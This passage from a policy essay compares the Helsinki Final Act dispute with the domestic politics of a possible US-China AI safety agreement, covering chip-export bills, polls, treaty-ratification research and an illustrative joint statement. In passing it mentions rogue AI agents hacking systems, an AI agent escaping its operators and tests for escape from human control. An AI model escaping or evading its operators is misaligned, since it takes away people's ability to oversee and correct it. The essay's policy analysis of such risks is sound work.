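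In the House, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs organised a similar appeal, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats announced on 18 September in *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). Both appeals came only from Democrats. In 1975 the Final Act had critics in both parties, but many people in both parties also accepted it.

Most supporters argue that Beijing has its own reasons to fear accidents, without claiming that it is trustworthy. Two days after the November elections, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026). The argument is stronger for dangers that would hurt both countries, such as an AI agent that escapes its operators,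 than for cyberattacks that one government orders against the other.

Some former American officials favour talks for a more self-interested reason. They told the South China Morning Post that safety discussions could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese negotiators can learn about the United States in the same way. The exchange is still worth having if the American side knows less about China than China knows about the United States, or if both sides become less likely to act on a false alarm.

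Brookings supports talks but wants the two governments to settle several practical questions first, including who attends, how to treat models that anyone can download, whether China may use American models, and how the talks relate to chip controls. Chip controls are the most sensitive of these issues in Congress. Beijing has an interest in asking for chips in return for cooperation on safety, and American critics would see that as proof that the talks were a trap.

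Supporters still have few results to point to. Three years after Woodside, the two governments have a channel and a military understanding, but have published neither the channel's rules nor the understanding's text. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advises against either expecting a slowdown or ruling one out, which seems about right.

### What Congress has tried to stop

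Congress has not tried to restrict presidents' talks with China, but it has tried to limit which sales to China they can allow. The main bills would all tighten export controls on chips or the machines that make them.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries | The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill; negotiators dropped it that December |
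| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress 30 days to review, and a chance to block, sales of advanced chips to China | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent over the internet | The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in 2026 |

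The GAIN AI Act's sponsors ranged from Banks to the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren. Nvidia said it had never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, so the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, also opposed it. Trump approved the H200 sales a few days after negotiators removed the act from the defence bill.

Mast wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act in response. He modelled it on the law for foreign arms sales, which requires the president to notify Congress before a large sale and lets Congress block it by resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so opponents of a sale usually need two-thirds of both chambers. The bill would therefore have given Congress more notice and publicity than power to stop sales. Even so, the vote showed that nearly all the committee's Republicans were willing to restrain a president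 of their own party on this subject.

They did not turn that willingness into law before the elections. On 18 November the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026) still publicised Moolenaar's call for Congress to pass bipartisan export-control legislation. Two days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened the rules itself, including those for overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Pressure from Congress may have contributed, but the Nvidia scandal is at least as likely an explanation.

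None of the four bills would prevent Trump from signing an AI safety agreement. Congress can prohibit cooperation, as it has since 2011 by barring NASA from working directly with China without special approval. The 2022 reporting law still requires the administration to send Congress significant non-binding agreements, but an understanding that a treasury secretary describes on television may have little text to send.

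### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Cantwell and Meeks, who were among those who asked Trump in September to negotiate with Xi, are the senior Democrats on the Senate Commerce and House Foreign Affairs committees and are in line to chair them. Mast and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships. The House will also have to decide whether to renew the Select Committee on China, which expires with the current Congress.

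The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills they blamed on data centres. The firm did not list China among the main AI issues.

Voters gave Democrats no clear mandate on China, or even on AI. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely now, though it would still need Trump's signature.

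A Democratic Congress will probably be more open to talks with China but no more open to chip sales. Warren helped write the GAIN AI Act, and Democrats joined Republicans in voting for the AI OVERWATCH Act in committee. Trump can keep making non-binding agreements with Xi without Congress's approval. A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, including many from Republicans who have spent two years warning about the Chinese threat.

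The elections may also have given Trump a reason to want results from Xi, though not on AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that a deal on farm goods could help Trump after Republican losses in agricultural states. Chen thought both governments might prefer to start with farm goods because AI and chip controls are much more contentious.

### What Americans tell pollsters

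Most Americans want AI safety rules and also want the United States to lead in AI. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Asked to choose, 80 per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. In the same survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

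The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 adults that autumn. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The institute had a clear interest in this result, but it is consistent with Gallup's.

American opinion of China in general had become less hostile. In July 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked 2,148 adults whether the United States should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively work to limit its power. Fifty-three per cent chose cooperation, up from 40 per cent a year earlier, and 44 per cent chose limiting its power. Democrats accounted for much of the change.

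None of these three polls included a question about an AI agreement with Beijing, and the answers would depend heavily on the wording. Someone who favours both safety rules and an American lead could support a mutual pause if the pollster mentioned inspections but oppose it if the pollster mentioned Chinese theft.

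## What the Helsinki dispute suggests for AI agreements with rival governments

Americans also judge an agreement with an adversary by who proposes it. According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China, because voters who would have suspected a liberal of weakness trusted a lifelong anti-communist. Political scientists have since tested the idea, including in an experiment about a dispute with China set in 2027.

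### The hawk's advantage

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) ran a series of survey experiments to find out whether Americans treat hawks, leaders who favour confrontation, differently from doves, who favour compromise. Mattes and Weeks (2018) give the figures for a survey of 1,200 US citizens in April and May 2017. Respondents read about a fictional President Richards, who faced very tense relations with Beijing. Some read that he was a hawk and others that he was a dove. Half then learned that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there, and the other half that he had changed nothing.

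Compared with doing nothing, the gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and 12 for a hawk. When respondents then learned that China had taken advantage, both kinds of president lost support, the dove more heavily. When they learned that China had been friendly in return, the hawk gained support and the dove still lost some. Respondents were more confident that a peace gesture served the national interest when a hawk made it. But the experiment left out much of what Ford faced, because no senator or newspaper attacked President Richards.

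Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, ask how much more a dove has to pay for the same agreement. They built a mathematical model of how the Senate approves arms treaties. In it, a politician's satisfaction with defence spending is

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician cares about the contest with the rival. A hawk has a high g.

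As an invented example, suppose the United States spends 15 per cent and its rival 10, and a treaty would cut these to 14 and 5. A hawk with a g of 0.9 gains if the rival complies and loses if it cheats by staying at 10. A dove with a g of 0.4 gains either way, because he wanted to spend less anyway. Senators can therefore infer from the hawk's signature that he expects the rival to comply, but they can't tell from the dove's signature what he expects.

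A dove can get round this by winning the support of a senator who knows the subject and distrusts the rival. In return, the senator usually gets extra military spending that the treaty does not cover. Other senators can learn from the endorsement even when they know about this trade, because an informed hawk would have demanded much more to endorse a treaty he expected the rival to break.

Kreps and colleagues tested the argument on two pairs of treaties. In 1972 the Senate approved Nixon's treaty on missile defences by 88 votes to 2. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, had expected trouble from right-wing Republicans but wrote that they had "nowhere else to go". In 1979 Carter needed Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, to vouch for SALT II. Nunn wanted defence spending to rise by at least 4 to 5 per cent in real terms. Carter had asked for 3 per cent and conceded about 4 before the Soviet invasion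 of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances of ratification. The Senate approved George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty by 95 to 0 in 2003. It approved Obama's similar New START treaty by 71 to 26 in 2010, after he had promised $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation.

Four treaties are too few to fully separate the effect of a president's reputation from that of his circumstances. Relations with Moscow were worse in 1979 and 2010 than when the two Republicans signed. Still, the records of the bargaining with Nunn and others support the claim that Democrats had to concede more.

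Most of this work concerns leaders who face voters. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) extends it to dictators and argues that hawks are best placed to make peace in democracies and doves in autocracies. His two cases are Reagan with Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin of Israel with Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Both ended in peace, so they cannot show that other pairings fail. Goldfien also cites two recent studies arguing that foreigners prefer to negotiate with doves. A hawk may therefore find it easier to win support for an agreement at home but harder to negotiate one.

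### Ford and Trump as hawks

Ford had supported the Vietnam War and kept asking Congress for more defence money, so he should have had an easier time defending the Final Act than a liberal Democrat would have. Perhaps he did, since most voters never took much interest in it.

But the hawk's advantage depends on acting out of character, and Ford was continuing a policy that Republicans had followed for years. Conservatives no longer took a Republican president's willingness to deal with Moscow as a sign that the deal was sound. In the model, the president also has better information about the rival than most senators do, but conservatives doubted that Ford knew anything they did not. The argument over Helsinki was about symbolism and the worth of Soviet promises, and anyone could form an opinion on those from the public record.

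Ford also had no hawk to vouch for him. In 1972 Nixon had won over Henry Jackson by backing Jackson's demand for equal limits in the next arms treaty. Ford seems to have offered Jackson nothing comparable in 1975, and he dropped the Baltic sentence, though keeping it would have done him very little harm. By then the Republican right had an alternative to Ford, because Reagan was preparing to run.

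Reagan fits the theory better. He endorsed the Madrid document in 1983 with far less opposition from conservatives than Ford had faced, though there was no summit for them to attack. In 1988 the Senate approved his treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5.

Trump is harder to classify. Mattes and Weeks thought in 2018 that his threats against North Korea might help him sell an agreement with it, while Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were sceptical in a companion article. He escalated a trade war with China in 2025, but a year later he was "remarkably warm" to Xi in Washington, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so Republican opponents of an AI agreement cannot run against him in a primary, but they can press the 2028 candidates to promise to abandon it. A Democratic successor who wanted to keep the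 agreement would probably have to offer something in return for support.

### A commission or a vote

The 1976 law gave Congress a role only after the president had signed, while the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 gave it one before an agreement took effect. The United States and five other powers were then negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Obama planned to make the deal a political commitment, like the Final Act, so the Senate would not vote on it as a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen".

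Congress passed the review act in May, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. Its main authors were Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican who had helped Obama pass New START, and Ben Cardin, a Maryland Democrat and long-serving member of the Helsinki Commission. It set out these steps:

1. Within five days of reaching an agreement, the president had to send Congress the whole text and an assessment of whether the United States could verify it.
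2. Congress had 30 days to review it, or 60 if the text arrived between 10 July and 7 September.
3. During the review, the president could not lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed by law.
4. Congress could approve the agreement, disapprove it or do nothing. Only a resolution of disapproval would stop the president from lifting those sanctions, and he could veto it.
5. If the agreement went ahead, the president had to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying.

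Opponents therefore needed two-thirds of both chambers to block the agreement, whereas Obama would have needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Negotiators finished the agreement on 14 July. In September, 58 senators voted to hold a vote on disapproval, two fewer than needed, and the House rejected a resolution of approval by 269 to 162. No Republican in either chamber voted for the agreement.

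The agreement took effect in January 2016, and the United States took part for a little over two years. Trump had campaigned against it. He refused to make the certification in October 2017 and withdrew in May 2018. The review act did not cause this, but its deadlines forced him to decide every 90 days whether to vouch for a deal he despised. The vote had also put every Republican in Congress on record as declining to support the deal.

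The Final Act lasted much better. Reagan had attacked it, but he kept the United States in the review meetings. By then the commission was using the text against Moscow, and former opponents could work with the commission without having voted for the agreement.

But much of the difference lay in the agreements themselves. Iran gained access to billions of dollars, and a president could revoke that access. The Final Act gave Moscow a summit that no later president could undo, and keeping the agreement afterwards required almost nothing of the United States. Even a two-thirds vote in the Senate would not have guaranteed that the Iran agreement survived. Trump later withdrew from Reagan's missile treaty and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights, both of which the Senate had approved.

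People were better informed under the review act, because Congress and the public had two months to study the Iran agreement. Ford's critics had about a week to study the text of the Final Act before the signing.

### An illustration: a joint statement on AI dangers

The rest of this example is an illustration, and no government has proposed the text. Suppose that in 2027 the American and Chinese leaders sign a short, non-binding statement with five promises:

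1. Each government will have its companies test their most capable models before release. The tests will cover help with biological weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, and attempts to escape human control.
2. Each will warn the other within 72 hours of a serious AI incident that could cross borders.
3. Neither will be the first to use AI to attack the other's power grids, banks or hospitals.
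4. People, not machines, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons and on major military operations.
5. The two sides will meet every year to review what each has done.

The third promise follows *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which outlines a possible path to much stricter controls. The first step is a joint declaration by the two leaders that includes a "No First Use" policy for AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The fourth promise combines the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, with the understanding on military operations that Bessent described in November 2026. The two governments have not published a joint text of that understanding.

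The second would fill a gap in the warning channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

**The charge of legitimation.** Critics would say that the statement presents the Chinese Communist Party as a responsible guardian of a technology it uses to watch and censor people. They would find support in Chinese state media. In September, Xinhua's brief bulletin *Urgent* (2026) described the AI dialogue as part of a consensus reached during Xi's state visit.

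American officials might also help opponents of an agreement. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the two nations could reconcile competition "with the responsibilities of leadership". He was defending the talks, but an opponent could quote the phrase as proof that Washington had accepted Beijing as a joint leader.

The charge would be partly fair, since Xi would gain some prestige, but the silence on surveillance could do more damage. Ford could at least point to the humanitarian provisions in basket three, which his critics later used themselves. A statement confined to technical dangers would give campaigners for Uyghurs or Hong Kong no such provisions to use.

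The two governments could probably agree on disclaimers that the statement is not a treaty, does not change either side's position on Taiwan, and does not limit export controls. Beijing would find the last one hardest to accept. The United States would also want to say that nothing in the text approves the use of AI to punish people for their opinions. China would almost certainly refuse to sign that, so the American president would have to say it alone.

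He should say it at the signing, as Baltic Americans wanted Ford to do in 1975. Beijing could answer with its own statement, perhaps calling chip controls contrary to the spirit of the agreement. That would be unpleasant, but at least everyone would know before the ceremony ended that the two sides disagreed.

Each sentence added to say what an agreement does not do makes the agreement easier to dismiss. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and AI as brief, non-binding and "easy to dismiss as diplomatic choreography". Disclaimers also would not remove the photograph of the two leaders shaking hands.

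Ford met the ethnic leaders the day before he left for Europe, when it was too late to change the text. For an AI agreement with Beijing, the White House would need to consult critics while the wording was still open, starting with people whose distrust of Beijing is beyond question, such as Moolenaar and Banks among Republicans or Warren among Democrats. Warren and other senators held a news conference about Trump's dealings with Xi as the September summit began, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

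The senators would probably want tighter chip controls in exchange for their votes. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that many Republicans now want these too. Kreps and colleagues found no sign that Moscow objected when Carter and Obama promised more military spending to win votes. But Beijing wants the chip controls lifted, so a concession that won over the senators might lead Beijing to reject the agreement. Funding to defend American hospitals and power grids against AI-assisted attacks would be a safer concession.

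AI companies would also have to see the draft. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wants the government to work closely with them so that officials do not accidentally reveal secrets, while keeping the companies' own interests in mind. Taiwanese, Uyghur, Tibetan and Hong Kong organisations should also see the draft early. They will object in any case, and the Baltic groups showed in 1975 that timely objections can improve a text.

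**How to explain the statement.** Most voters would hardly notice it. In December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, a Pew survey found that 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. The first audience would be a few thousand suspicious people who follow China closely, and they would read the text carefully. Publishing it a month before the signing would treat them better than Ford treated his critics.

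The best public argument is James Walkinshaw's, reported by Robles and DiMolfetta, that Beijing also fears rogue AI agents. It supports the first two promises without requiring anyone to trust China, but does little to support the third.

The president should also avoid promising too much. Setting a date for the first test of the warning channel would give people something to check within months. The 1977 review meeting did this for the Helsinki Final Act, but on a slower schedule. He should say the same things in Beijing that he says in Washington.

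**What a commission would monitor.** Congress could create a body like the one of 1976, with the same power to summon witnesses and documents.

| Promise | What the commission could examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | American companies' test records; Chinese companies' published reports and downloadable models | It could not compel Chinese companies to hand over anything |
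| Warnings within 72 hours | Whether warnings matched incidents that later became public | Some incidents would never become public |
| No first AI cyberattack | Findings of intelligence agencies and security companies | Attackers hide, and investigators may not know whether they used AI |
| Human military decisions | Published doctrine, exercises and testimony from officials | Outsiders cannot see who or what gave an order |
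| Yearly review | Who attended and what each side reported | A meeting can take place without changing anything |

The commission would probably learn far more about American than Chinese compliance, because it could subpoena OpenAI but not DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Opponents of the agreement would then complain that Congress was policing its own side. The Helsinki Commission reported on American conduct in 1979 and emerged stronger, but it had already spent years collecting evidence against Moscow.

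The body would need engineers, people who read Chinese, and permission to see secret material. It would also have to publish enough to be useful, because it would have very little influence if it could tell the public only that it had concerns.

### Cold War comparisons in writing on AI

Writers on AI look to nuclear arms control more often than to Helsinki. Kissinger himself did so in an October 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, which argued that the United States and China should discuss limits on AI. They drew on the history of arms control but warned against copying it, because companies lead the development of AI and nobody can count software the way governments counted missiles.

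*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews many such borrowings. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace", for example, draws on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Participating countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly deny essential inputs to countries that stayed out. The review also covers a study of the space race that stresses the role of prestige in driving technological rivalry. Brezhnev's long campaign for a summit suggests that prestige can also lead a government to negotiate.

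Several scholars in the review point out that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology with thousands of ordinary uses. A government therefore cannot treat every advance in AI as an arms build-up. The scholars still find the nuclear comparison useful for thinking about rivalry under the threat of catastrophe.

Singer explicitly rejects détente as a model. He calls a grand bargain that would broadly relax competition over AI "neither realistic nor desirable", and he would refuse any deal that eased chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises. In his account, the 2024 talks in Geneva failed partly because the Chinese side came hoping to get those controls lifted. He wants narrow talks about how to test models for extreme dangers. Even in those talks, he thinks neither side should share specialised biological knowledge or explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive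 data.

He thinks such talks have become possible because China now takes the dangers more seriously. A Shanghai laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

Singer's narrow approach has a clear advantage, since a technical agreement on testing gives critics less to attack than a declaration on the future of Europe did. But the Helsinki negotiation produced something useful partly because it was broad. Moscow wanted language on frontiers and a summit, so the West could ask for family visits and human rights in return. If both sides want only the same test methods, they have less to disagree about but also less to trade.

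China Focus argues that the features of the two economies that made tariffs fail could support cooperation on AI safety, but only until commercial networks grow large enough to work around any rules, which is a reason to act soon.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Helsinki Commission could often check whether the Soviet authorities had kept a promise by asking the family concerned. A husband knew, for example, whether they had given his wife in Kyiv permission to join him. A promise to test AI models properly before release is harder to check, because nobody outside a company can see whether it did so, and careless testing may do no visible harm for months.

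Limits on training would be somewhat easier to check than promises about testing, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a story in which governments accept such limits after having to shut down a dangerous system and delete every copy. An agreement to limit training would be far more demanding than the statement imagined here, and governments might sign it only after a serious scare.

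With AI, companies hold much of the kind of evidence that governments held in 1975. The State Department had its own cables from Moscow, and the commission could read them. American officials learn about the newest AI models largely from the firms that build them, and those firms want to sell their products and protect their secrets.

Companies also complicate the domestic politics. Kreps and colleagues point out that few interest groups get involved in arms control, so a president has fewer people to satisfy. AI is closer to trade policy, because chip designers, model developers and cloud companies all lobby Congress, and any of them might want something in exchange for its support.

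Compared with Helsinki, the greatest weakness of an AI agreement may be the lack of dissidents to report breaches. Orlov and his friends made the Final Act useful because they lived under the government that was breaking it and were willing to go to prison for saying so. Religious believers and would-be emigrants who had suffered personally brought them cases. A breach of a rule on model testing has no obvious victim to report it. An engineer in Hangzhou might know about the breach, but would risk prosecution for revealing secrets and would have no movement to turn to. Promises about surveillance or censorship would be different, because people would know when the police used AI against them, but those are the promises Beijing is least likely to make.

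The president would also be unable to defend a two-country AI statement by pointing to other signatories, as Ford could with the Final Act. Ford could say that the Pope's representative had signed it, and Schmidt could ask whether every other Western leader was a fool. Opponents could treat the AI statement as a private arrangement between two men.

AI also changes faster than the issues covered at Helsinki. The first review meeting opened more than two years after the signing, and frontiers and exit permits had changed little in that time. AI companies replace their best models within months, so a yearly review could spend most of its time on systems that nobody used any more.

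Finally, the United States might have to give up something of value. Ford could argue, correctly, that Europe would be no worse off if Helsinki failed. A similar defence would work for the illustrative statement, because most of its promises require little sacrifice, but not for an agreement that paused American development or released advanced chips. China could keep the chips after breaking its side of the bargain, and the United States might need years to recover a lost lead. Such an agreement would resemble the Iran deal more than the Final Act, and Congress would have good reason to insist on a vote before it took effect.
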